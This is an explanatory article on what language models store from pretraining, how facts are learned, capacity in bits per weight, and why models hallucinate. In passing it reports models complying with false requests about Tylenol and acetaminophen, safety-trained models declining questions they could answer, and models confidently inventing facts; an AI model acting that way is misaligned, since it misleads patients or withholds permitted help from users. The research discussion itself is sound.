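# What language models remember from pretraining, and why they do not always say it

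## What does it mean for a language model to know a fact?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of a passage. It learns to do this from a huge collection of writing. Good prediction often depends on facts, so the model learns many of them, such as capitals, birth dates and the brand names of drugs. People now ask chatbots built on these models questions they once would have looked up in an encyclopedia. The chatbots also produce falsehoods, including some about facts that the same model gets right when asked in a different way.

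Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen, the painkiller that Europeans call paracetamol, so as a drug neither can be safer than the other. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives "Tell me why acetaminophen is safer than tylenol" as an example of a request that a patient might make in good faith. The models in its experiment mostly complied with requests to recommend a drug under one name over the same drug under the other, even though they could match brand names to generic names almost without error.

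Whether these models knew the two names to be equivalent depends on which of three senses of "know" is meant. A model stores a fact if the numbers that make up the model hold it in some form, recalls it if it can produce it in answer to a question, and expresses it if the fact shapes what the model writes when the user wants something else, such as a persuasive letter. In the drug case, the models could match the names, so they had stored the equivalence and could recall it, but they failed to express it. Teaching them more pharmacology would not fix this failure. By contrast, a model whose training text never mentioned an obscure poet's birthplace has not stored that fact, and rewording the question will not help.

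### How a model produces an answer

Models handle text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of longer ones. Given a string of tokens, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The probability of a whole answer $a$ to a question $q$ then follows by multiplication:

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i} P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. To write, the program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. It can either take the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). With sampling, the same question may get different answers on different runs.

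The model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer replaces the list of numbers that represents a token with a new list, the token's hidden state at that layer, which takes in information from the surrounding text. After the last layer, the model turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The numbers that govern these steps are the model's weights, and large models have billions of them. The weights stay fixed during a conversation and contain whatever the model retains from training.

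Training sets the weights in two stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the training program runs passages of text through the model and adjusts the weights slightly each time to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody labels the sentences true or false. "Dante was born in Florence" affects the weights because linking Dante to Florence helps the model predict the last word. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, using example answers, human preferences or other rewards. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model's weights to favor outputs with high predicted ratings.

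A model's parametric knowledge consists of the facts stored in its weights. Its other source of information is the prompt. If a user pastes in a leaflet stating that Tylenol contains acetaminophen, the model can repeat this without having stored it. The model can also pick up the user's mistakes from the prompt.

Memory of a text is also different from memory of a fact. A model shows verbatim memorisation if it continues "Four score and seven years ago" with the rest of Lincoln's sentence. Completing "Lincoln gave the Gettysburg Address in ___" with 1863 is a sign of a stored fact. The fact is usable if the model can also work with it, for example by calculating that the speech was 37 years old in 1900. A true statement is any output that matches the world, whatever produced it; a model might print 1863 only because that year often appears near Lincoln's name in books about the Civil War.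 A model can also memorise a popular misquotation as exactly as the real line.

### Filling blanks and sitting exams

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, proposed a simple test of what a model has stored. They wrote each fact as a triple, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), and counted a model as knowing it if the model ranked the right word above some 21,000 others to fill the blank in "Dante was born in ___". BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million weights, put the right word first for 32.3% of about 34,000 facts from the database Wikidata. A conventional fact-extraction program, working from sentences that stated the facts, scored 33.8%.

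Petroni and colleagues cautioned that BERT might have learned only which names tend to occur together. In one of their examples, the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT-large gave Rome and Florence the same probability to within rounding, about 17% each, with Naples just behind. Rome came first, so the test counted the answer as wrong. If Florence, the correct answer, had come first, the test would have counted it as a fact the model knew, even though it looks mostly like a guess that an Italian composer came from an Italian city.

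Researchers then tested models on real questions. Most question-answering systems of the time could look things up, which Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, compare to an open-book exam. They gave Google's T5 models a closed-book exam, in which the models had some further training in answering questions and then had to answer without any documents. On TriviaQA, a set of questions from quiz websites, the score rose from 29.1% for the smallest model, with 220 million weights, to 50.1% for the largest, with 11 billion. Bigger models evidently held more facts or retrieved more of the facts they held, but the exam cannot distinguish between the two.

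Marking was also a problem. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers that the automatic marker had rejected on another set of questions, and found that only 93 were plainly wrong. One question asked where the US launches space shuttles from. The model answered "kennedy lc39b", a launch pad in Florida, but the marker rejected this because the reference answer was "florida".

The wording of the question lowered scores even more. Jiang (2019) points out in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* that a model might fail on "Obama is a ___ by profession" but succeed on "Obama worked as a ___". An automatic search for better wordings raised accuracy on the fill-in-the-blank test from 31.1% to 39.6%, so any single wording gives only a lower bound on what a model has stored.

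The number of facts a model appears to know depends on the rule for counting them. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested BERT-large on several paraphrases of each fact, between eight and nine on average, and limited its choice to plausible answers. The model was right on 48.1% of the facts with the original wording, 65.7% with at least one wording and 29.5% with every wording. Accepting one correct answer as enough gives the model several chances to guess right. Requiring a correct answer to every wording does not rule out guesswork either. A dummy program in the same study, which always gave the most common answer for the type of fact, was perfectly consistent across wordings and scored 23.1% on this strictest count.

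Other tests altered the sentence. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) added a stray word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", to test whether models would still complete the sentence correctly. It also inserted negations to test whether the completion would change with the meaning. Often the completion stayed the same. As Elazar and colleagues summarise the work, models tended to generate both a fact and its negation.

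Even a perfect set of paraphrases tests only the facts somebody thought to ask about. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) instead prompts models to list all the facts they have on each of 10,000 subjects, and checks the lists against Wikipedia and other web documents for accuracy and coverage. This removes the bias introduced by choosing the questions, but a fact's absence from the list doesn't show that the model lacks it, since the model might still supply it in reply to a direct question.

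### Rival criteria

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a model knows a fact by how consistently it scores correct answers above plausible wrong ones, rather than by a single answer. Suppose the question is where the Empire State Building stands, and a model gives Chicago a probability of 40%, New York City 35%, NYC 20% and Boston 5%. If each answer were a single token, greedy decoding would yield Chicago. Yet the two names for the correct city have 55% of the probability between them, so sampling would give a correct answer more often than not. There are four ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and the model scores the correct answer higher in two of them, so its score for this question is 0.5. Full knowledge means scoring the correct answer higher in every pair, under every paraphrase of the question. Partial scores need some caution, because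 BERT-large ranked Florence above nearly every other city for Conti and would score highly on this measure, though it may have learned only the approximate region.

The score can also come from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge when such an internal score ranks answers better than any external one. This makes a readable internal state a criterion for knowledge, but a researcher may be able to read information that plays no part in what the model does. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) compares such information to tracks in the snow, from which a walker can learn which animals passed even though the snow does not know. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) therefore sets conditions beyond a probe's accuracy. The internal state should be coherent,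 so that a statement and its denial do not both come out as likely, it should work uniformly across subject areas, and the model should use it in producing its output. Coherence alone proves little, because many different internal structures are likely to satisfy it.

The most demanding criterion comes from philosophy. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, translate five philosophical accounts of knowledge into conditions on a model. One defines knowledge as a strict form of true belief: the model must have high confidence in the statement relative to its alternatives, believe whatever follows from it, and believe nothing that contradicts it. The justified true belief account relaxes the demand for consistency but requires a justification, such as a sound chain of reasoning or a source in the training data. The virtue account requires the belief to come from a process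 that aims at truth. A pragmatic account requires only a belief whose relevant consequences probably hold. The last treats knowledge as a basic concept that can't be explained in simpler terms, and Fierro and colleagues find little use for it in testing models.

They try the accounts on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with the statement that platypuses are mammals. The model affirms the statement, but it also affirms that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. On the strict account, then, it does not know the fact. On the justification account it does, because it can explain correctly, step by step, why platypuses count as mammals. It also knows the fact on the pragmatic account, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of nearly all mammals. The strict verdict seems harsh, since plenty of people who know what a platypus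 is would also say that mammals bear live young.

Experts are divided as well. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 volunteers, about half of them philosophers and more than a third computer scientists. The virtue account drew the most agreement, from 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists, although it is the one nobody quite knows how to test on a model. When asked whether language models of the day had knowledge, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while the computer scientists split almost evenly, with 31% saying no and 34% yes.

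### Does a model believe anything?

Much of the disagreement is about belief, which most of these accounts treat as part of knowledge. Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that hidden states represent the world, but argue that this does not make them beliefs. Beliefs are held to a standard of truth, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false, unlike a daydream. The standard in pretraining is fit with the training text, so an internal state that reproduces an error in the text is not defective. On this argument, pretraining alone generally does not produce beliefs. Post-training might, if it rewards truthful answers, because truth would then be part of the standard for the model's internal states. Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters reward what they take to be true, which weakens the case for post-training.

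For models that do qualify, Hofweber and colleagues propose a measure of how strongly a model believes a statement $p$. One puts the question "Is it the case that $p$?" and compares the probability of all forms of assent, $as(p)$, with that of all forms of dissent, $ds(p)$:

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

If a model puts 60% of its probability on versions of yes, 20% on versions of no and the rest on evasions, its strength of belief is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This measures only the belief revealed in the model's answers, so it fails for a model that has learned to lie.

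*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) divides the debate into inflationists, who ascribe mental states to language models, and deflationists, who refuse to. It defends a moderate inflationism, restricted to ascriptions that carry little metaphysical weight. Other work treats belief as a tool for prediction. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a belief elicited from a model predicts its other outputs. It concludes that talk of beliefs can be a useful abstraction, but allows that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the model believes anything. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also favours the predictive approach, but warns that the beliefs one ascribes to a model shift with context far more than those of people or animals, and that models readily take the description of a situation as a cue to play a role. The letter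 about Tylenol therefore does not show on its own whether the model failed to use the fact or was playing an advocate who ignores it.

Experimenters can leave open the question of belief if they define in advance what counts as knowing. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) count a fact as known only if the model correctly answers both the original question and an independent paraphrase before any pressure begins. Few facts pass this check. Llama 3.2 3B, another small Meta model, passed on 313 of 1,500 questions, the best result among the eight models they ran on their own machines. The check tests only behaviour, and Dutta and colleagues note that identifying a representation of the fact inside the model requires separate evidence.

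## How does pretraining store facts, and how many fit?

A fact enters a model's parametric knowledge during pretraining when enough small adjustments to the model's weights add up, with no separate step for storing it. The number of adjustments needed depends mostly on how often the fact appears in the training data and in how many different wordings.

### One fact through training

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how invented facts were learned by OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its training data and copies saved during training. They resumed training from one of these copies and added passages about things that do not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. After each training step, they measured the probability the model assigned to the key phrase in each test sentence. Some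 test sentences repeated a sentence from the passage, some paraphrased one, and some required the model to combine several sentences from the passage.

Soon after the model trained on a passage, the key phrases became more probable in all three kinds of sentence, most of all in the repeated ones. Then training went on with other text and the gain began to fade, presumably because the later adjustments shifted the same weights. Chang and colleagues track the share of the gain that survives $t$ steps after its peak:

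$$R(t) = \frac{\ell(t_{\text{peak}} + t) - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell(t_{\text{peak}}) - \ell_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the logarithm of the phrase's probability. If it rises from −10 to −8 and slips back to −9, the model has kept half of the gain. Against the logarithm of the number of steps, this share falls along a nearly straight line, so the model loses about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. (Chang and colleagues call this a power law, though a straight line of this kind is strictly a logarithmic decay.)

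Repetition counteracts this fading. In the main experiment, each passage appeared ten times, once every 100 steps, and each repetition added to what remained of the earlier gains. If the gap were long enough, those gains would disappear before the passage returned. Chang and colleagues therefore infer a learnability threshold, a maximum gap between a fact's appearances beyond which the model never learns the fact, however long training lasts. A fact that appears only once in the training text is the extreme case. They extrapolated this threshold from the fitted lines and expect it to differ between facts, for instance with the number of related facts in the training text.

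It also depends on how the developer runs the training. OLMo's weights normally change once for every 2,048 sequences of text. When Chang and colleagues cut this to 128, each exposure produced a larger jump, but the model forgot faster. The estimated threshold became dozens of times smaller.

The version of OLMo with 7 billion weights gained more from each exposure than the one with 1 billion. But a copy that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than a copy that had trained on 170 billion. Chang and colleagues suggest that larger and more varied collections help because more facts appear often enough for these gains to build up.

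### General patterns first, individuals later

OLMo could already write fluent English when it was shown text about the Martian government. To watch factual memory form from the start, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch on artificial biographies. Each invented person had a unique name and six attributes: a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a field of study, an employer and a place of residence. They tested the models on sentence patterns held back from each person's training biographies, so that remembering a training sentence word for word would not be enough.

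The model learned in three phases. In the first, which was very short, it learned which values are possible and how common each one is. A model that knew only these statistics would give the right birthplace a probability of 0.5% if there were 200 equally common birthplaces. In the second phase, performance stayed at the level these statistics allow, and the length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The model began to link particular people to their attributes only in the third phase.

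During the plateau, the model is building the attention patterns it needs to recall facts. Models of this type, called transformers, have attention layers, which carry information from one token to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and work much like a lookup table. To predict a birthplace, the model needs attention to carry information from the person's name to the place where the answer goes. Until it does, corrections from wrong guesses are spread over irrelevant words, and the name's entry in the table hardly improves. Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by training a new model with attention patterns copied from a fully trained one, and the plateau disappeared. Patterns copied from very early in training worked worse than untrained ones, probably because they focused on words like "born in" at the expense of the name.

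Confident errors begin with the third phase. During the plateau, the model's predictions about a person outside the training data follow the general statistics, so they are suitably vague. Once the model starts to learn about individuals, it also starts to put high probability on particular wrong values for people it has no information about. It is less confident about these people than about those in the training data, so its confidence still helps distinguish the two groups. But nothing in the training makes it return to its earlier, vague predictions.

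When Zucchet and colleagues continued training their models on biographies of new people only, performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies reduced the damage but did not prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns barely changed, and a toy network without any attention showed the same behaviour, so the likely cause is that new entries in the feed-forward layers corrupt old ones. These models had about 44 million weights and trained only on biographies, and the collapse may well be milder in a large model trained on more varied text.

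### Why frequency predicts recall, and where it fails

If gains accumulate and fade, models should remember common facts best. This is hard to check on real text, because a search for "Buffalo Bills" misses a passage that only calls them "the team", while a search for "Buffalo" also finds the city and the animal. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled direct and indirect mentions of more than 7 million people, places and things in English Wikipedia, and trained models of up to 1 billion weights on the labelled text. They could then look up every training passage that mentions both the subject of a question and its answer.

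The number of passages that mention both a fact's subject and its answer predicted accuracy better than the number that mention either one alone, and better than the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page. On PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure subjects, the models answered 7.4% of questions correctly overall, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appear together. Larger models did better on facts whose subject and answer appear together in at least 100 passages, but little better on rarer facts, at least in this range of sizes.

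*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did a similar count for the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo, using 1,197 facts in 12 languages. Late in training, the chance that the model recalled a fact correlated at 0.93 with the logarithm of the fact's frequency, where 1 is a perfect straight line. The relationship was already strong after 30,000 steps. Accuracy in English reached about 80% by step 50,000 and improved little over the next 350,000 steps.

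This high correlation describes facts in bulk, and frequency is a much weaker guide to whether the model recalls any single fact. For each language, Liu and colleagues looked for the frequency cutoff that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it did not. In English, the best cutoff was 108 documents, which classified about 82% of the facts correctly. Predicting success every time would have done nearly as well, because the model recalled about 80% of the facts. Most of the rule's mistakes, roughly 200, were frequent facts that the model got wrong. In Greek, the mistakes were mainly of the opposite kind, with the model recalling 190 facts that fell below the cutoff.

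The rare Greek facts that the model recalled seem to come mainly from English training text. Their hidden states were closer to those of their English versions than was the case for the rare Greek facts it missed. The recalled facts were also concentrated in categories with few possible answers, such as continents and religions. Liu and colleagues see this as a sign that names transfer easily between languages, but a guess is also most likely to be right in these categories.

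The model's failures on frequent facts are more puzzling. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model may have needed still more exposure, or that the wording of the question caused the error. The count is also crude, since a document can mention France and Paris without saying that Paris is the capital of France. Gottesman and colleagues found that, among facts with more than 1,000 shared passages, the model did better on those whose passages named both parties outright than on those whose passages used phrases like "the 47th president". They also found that the model can lose frequent facts it had learned. Between saved copies, it lost 5.2% of the facts in this most frequent group, while it gained 8% of those with ten shared passages or fewer.

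Frequency also affects how easily a prompt can override a fact. Gottesman and colleagues gave their largest model prompts like "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is" and counted how often it continued with the false answer. A copy saved early in training did so in 58% to 78% of cases. After about one pass through Wikipedia, the model gave the false answer much less often for facts whose subject and true answer often appeared together, and the drop was smaller for facts whose subject and answer rarely did. Facts that the model had switched between getting right and wrong during training were also easier to override. The model had no post-training and no user was pressuring it, so some of the variation in how firmly models hold to facts must come from pretraining.

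### Why varied wording beats repetition

The same number of exposures can leave a fact usable or almost useless. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, devised the artificial biographies that Zucchet and colleagues later adapted, and trained models on 100,000 of them. A typical biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and then gives her home town, university, field of study and employer. They then trained the models on questions and answers about half of the people, to teach the models the format, and tested them on questions about the other half.

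Models trained on a single fixed biography per person could reproduce the text but failed the questions. Another part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2023), reports 9.7% accuracy, and guessing would account for some of that because many of the employers were based in New York. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order. Larger models and longer training did not fix the failure when each person had only one biography.

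A question supplies only a name, while a fixed biography offers many other clues. If "Meta Platforms" always follows the same four sentences, a model can associate the employer with that whole passage. When the wording and order vary, the name is the only dependable clue, so the model has to associate the employer with the name. Allen-Zhu and Li confirmed this with probes, which showed that after varied training, the hidden state at the person's name contained nearly all of the attributes in easily readable form. After fixed training, the attributes were spread across the other words of the biography.

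Shuffling the sentences in the biographies or translating the biographies into French helped with this problem. Mixing the questions and answers into pretraining, instead of adding them afterwards, also helped. It brought accuracy to 86.6% for the half of the people who had no questions in the training data, even with only one biography each. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave a group of "celebrities" many different biographies, accuracy also rose for the people who still had only one.

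The effect of more varied text is easy to confuse with the effect of more text. *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) separated the two with a far more artificial setup, in which 100 facts, each a pair of tokens, appeared among random filler from ten templates. Each fact appeared about the same number of times, but in anywhere from one to nine of the templates. When variety was low, the model usually recalled facts almost perfectly in the familiar templates but failed in the others, and further training did not help. The exception was a version in which the facts always appeared at the same positions in the sequence, which was a strong enough cue to make up for the low variety.

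Variety slowed learning at first. After 3,000 steps, the facts with moderate variety were ahead, and those with the most variety overtook them later. The network had enough capacity to handle every template, since it did so when its training was varied enough. Behnia and colleagues traced the failure on new templates after low-variety training to the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back. When they took these layers from a model with varied training and froze them, the rest of the network could learn from low-variety data and still recall the facts in new templates.

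OLMo showed a milder effect. When Chang and colleagues repeated a passage word for word, the key phrases at first gained more probability than with paraphrased passages, even in differently worded test sentences. But the gain faded faster, and by step 2,000 the two methods had reached a similar level. OLMo's earlier training on ordinary text may explain the difference, since it had given the model plenty of practice with facts in varied wording, much as the celebrities did. This explanation is incomplete, because Allen-Zhu and Li cite later work that reproduced their result in an already pretrained Llama model with 7 billion weights. The experiments also measured different things, since a phrase can become more probable and still be far from the model's first choice as an answer.

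### Counting knowledge in bits

Measuring how many facts fit in a model requires a unit that counts a birth date as more information than a gender. The usual unit is the bit, the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Picking one of $D$ equally likely values takes $\log_2 D$ bits. In a later part of their *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) drew the contents of biographies at random from lists of known length, so the number of bits in each attribute is easy to calculate.

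| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| Field of study | 100 | 6.6 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.0 |
| City of work | follows from employer | 0 |

That comes to about 48 bits per person. The model must also store which names exist. For $N$ people whose names come from $N_0$ possible ones, with $D_a$ possible values for attribute $a$, the total is approximately

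$$B \approx N \log_2 \frac{N_0}{N} + N \sum_a \log_2 D_a$$

The formula leaves out the wording of the sentences and the bits needed to store the lists of possible values, which all the people share. With 100,000 people and 160 million possible names, a name takes about 10.6 bits and all the facts about one person, including the name, take about 58, so the collection contains about 5.8 million bits.

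Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of many sizes on up to 20 million such people. From each model's accuracy they calculated the minimum number of bits it must store, then divided by the number of weights. Models stored close to 2 bits per weight across a wide range of shapes and sizes when each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per weight when it had appeared 100 times. These counts are of appearances rather than passes through the data, since one pass through a large web collection might include a million mentions of the capital of the United States and two of an obscure bridge.

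Other text in the training data reduces how many useful facts a model can store. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if each fact appeared 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 if each appeared 1,000 times. Adding a special marker before the useful passages reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold. The model learned without further help to prioritize storing text that began with the marker, as it might with web pages that have "wikipedia.org" at the top.

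### Why another measurement gives 3.6 bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that language models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. They measure memorisation by how much a model's predictions help compress a text. A compression program needs $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode a token that the model gave probability $p$. If a string's tokens are drawn at random from a list of 2,048, each token takes 11 bits to encode without any knowledge of the string. If a trained model gives the right token a probability of one half, that token takes only 1 bit, so the model has memorised 10 bits about it.

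A model can often work out ordinary text from general rules, and Morris and colleagues try to separate this from memorisation. For example, a model that prints the value of 2 to the power of 100 may have memorised the number or calculated it. They therefore compare the trained model with a reference that represents the general patterns of the data, and count as memorisation only the extra bits the trained model saves in encoding the data. Random strings are useful because general rules cannot predict them. On these strings, total memorisation rose with the amount of data and then levelled off at what they take to be the model's capacity. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. On real text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to rely more on patterns that hold across passages.

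The measurements of 2 and 3.6 bits per weight can both be right, because they counted different things. With the random strings, every token counted towards the total, and the model had to reproduce each string only in its original form. With the biographies, only names and attributes counted, although the model's weights also had to handle dozens of ways of phrasing each one. The figure from Morris and colleagues is therefore closer to a storage limit for arbitrary data, and the one from Allen-Zhu and Li is closer to the amount of factual information a model can use in answers. Subtracting one from the other does not show that 1.6 bits per weight go to grammar, because the models, data and training all differed.

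### What fits in 8 billion weights

A model with 8 billion weights is small by present standards and can run on a good home computer. At 2 bits of knowledge per weight, it holds 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. The model's file takes up 16 gigabytes if each weight is stored in 16 bits.

The model has room for a billion facts if each takes 16 bits, like a birth date in the table. If it also needs 11 bits to identify the subject of each fact, each takes 27 bits and the number falls to about 590 million. Either number would halve if the model saw each fact only 100 times in training. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that even a model with 7 billion weights could hold more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined, although their figure for the textbooks is a judgement based on word counts.

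A very different experiment supports the figure of 2 bits. In *HOW MUCH INFORMATION CAN WE FIT INSIDE A TRANSFORMER?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest transformer that could memorise a given number of random facts without error. Each fact had the form (subject, relation, object), with one token for each part, so the model did not have to process sentences. They searched extensively for good training settings and showed the model each fact up to 40,000 times.

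Their headline result is that the model's width, meaning the length of its hidden states, had to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. The smallest model that could store 49,920 facts about 16,640 subjects still held only about 2.2 bits per weight, counting all its weights. Its layers had just 4,617 weights, less than one for every ten facts, but 99% of its roughly 321,000 weights were in the embedding table, which gives each token in the vocabulary its own list of numbers. This table had a row for every subject. Each fact's object was one of 16,640 possibilities and took about 14 bits to specify, so the facts required roughly 700,000 bits in all.

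When Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but spread them over fewer subjects and more relations, which shrank the table, the necessary width rose from 6 to about 46. The slow growth in width therefore depends on each subject having a private row of numbers. Real models lack this, since they build most names out of several shared tokens. It is also unknown whether the logarithmic rule holds beyond 50,000 facts. The experiment does show that training affects such estimates. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only two training settings, as in some earlier work, the models needed far more weights as the number of facts grew. They note that one earlier estimate, that memorising the database Wikidata would take about a trillion weights, came from models that had gone through their facts only 50 to 200 times.

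They also found that facts that follow a rule take less room. If every "sibling of" fact holds in both directions, a model can store half of them and derive the rest, and models trained on such data did need less width. Real knowledge has many such regularities, so a count based on random facts is a conservative estimate of how many true statements a model could support.

### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

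Many companies keep the size of their models secret. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) uses the capacity argument in reverse, estimating a model's size from the facts it knows. If a fact can't be worked out from other facts, a model must use some of its weights to store it, so a model that knows a larger number of obscure facts should be bigger. The test consists of 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. The hardest questions ask for facts such as the founding year of a little-known institution, or the research field and one real work of a computer scientist with a few dozen citations.

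Among 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, the score rose steadily with the logarithm of size, which accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. For a model outside the sample, the method's estimate would usually be within a factor of about three of the true size. That is precise enough to distinguish a model with 10 billion weights from one with 200 billion, but not from one with 20 billion.

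The link from score to size is empirical. At about 9 bits each, 1,400 facts take up 12,600 bits, which a few thousand weights could hold. The method works only if a model that knows these facts also knows a vast number of equally obscure ones, and a company could defeat it by training on the questions. The way Li chose the questions may also explain some of the close fit. To remove ambiguous questions, Li dropped any that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one missed, which favours questions on which stronger models do better.

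Small models have improved quickly at reasoning, and a recent one can match a much larger model from a few years earlier. Li found no such trend for obscure facts. Across 100 open models with known release dates, newer models answered about as many questions about these facts as older models of the same size. This would be expected if better methods can make a skill more compact but can't do the same for a fact such as a founding year.

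### Room for a fact is not access to it

Capacity figures are totals, so they don't show which facts a model has stored. They also depend on the test used to decide whether a fact is stored. The models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on a single biography per person could recite the biographies, so a count based on compressing the training text would include the birth dates and employers, while a count based on answers to questions would include very few of them. The scores that Li collected can understate what models have stored, because some models with heavy safety training decline to answer questions they could get right, which can lower their scores by tens of percentage points.

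Llama 3.2 3B, the small model that Dutta and colleagues tested, has about 3 billion weights. At 2 bits per weight and 16 bits per fact, it would have room for about 375 million facts. Yet it passed their check, which used a question and its paraphrase, on only about a fifth of the facts tested. It may never have stored the others, or may have stored some of them in a form that neither wording could retrieve.

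## Why does memorising the training text not guarantee accurate answers?

A model that had stored every fact in its training text and could retrieve it on request would still give wrong answers, because the text doesn't contain the answers to many questions and contains wrong answers to others. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in the right season. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

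Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would lead to such errors even if the training text contained no mistakes. A program could avoid errors by always printing "I don't know" or by copying random passages from an accurate text, but pretraining instead trains a model to give every possible passage a probability that matches how often such writing occurs. A model that does this well has to give some probability to statements it has never seen, and it often cannot tell which of them are true.

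### From writing statements to classifying them

The proof turns a language model into a classifier. Let $V$ be the set of true statements and $E$ the set of plausible false ones. Half of the classifier's test items come from $V$, in proportion to how often they occur in the text, and half come from $E$, all with equal chances. The classifier accepts a statement if the language model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of false statements. If $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the share of items it gets wrong, the probability that the language model writes something false satisfies

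$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match actual frequencies. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and the share of real text those statements make up.

In the proof, each false statement that the classifier accepts has a probability above $1/|E|$, so if it accepts 10% of the false statements, the model writes one of them more than 10% of the time. If the classifier also rejects 30% of the true items, a calibrated model must give the rejected statements 30% of its probability in total. The true ones among them account for very little of this, at most $1/|E|$ each, so nearly all of that 30% goes to falsehoods. Adding the two parts gives the formula, with a factor of 2 because each type of item makes up half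 of the test.

Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small. If the model gave the accepted statements too little total probability, scaling up all their probabilities together would improve its predictions, and training should find such a simple adjustment. The middle term is small whenever there are many ways to be wrong, as with birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

### Facts that appear only once

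A classifier can learn to reject misspelled words because spelling follows patterns, but it cannot learn to recognise the birthday of someone it has no information about. Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary. In their definition, each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a list of possible answers and independently of the answers to other questions. The training text sometimes contains the answer and sometimes contains "I don't know" instead.

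To find out how often a model will face arbitrary facts that it has never seen, they use a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species that turned up only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. For a training text with $N$ examples, the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by $N$. With a probability of at least 99%, any model trained on the text satisfies

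$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$.

Suppose a training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these statements concern people whose birthday appears only once, so the singleton rate is 20%. The second term subtracts about half a percentage point and the third about 1.5 points, so a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 18% of birthday questions wrong. This rate weights each person by how often their birthday appears in the text, so Einstein counts for far more than someone with a single obituary. With only a million statements, the third term grows to almost 12 points and the guaranteed minimum error rate falls to about 8%. The simpler claim that 20% singletons means at least 20% errors therefore holds only for very large collections.

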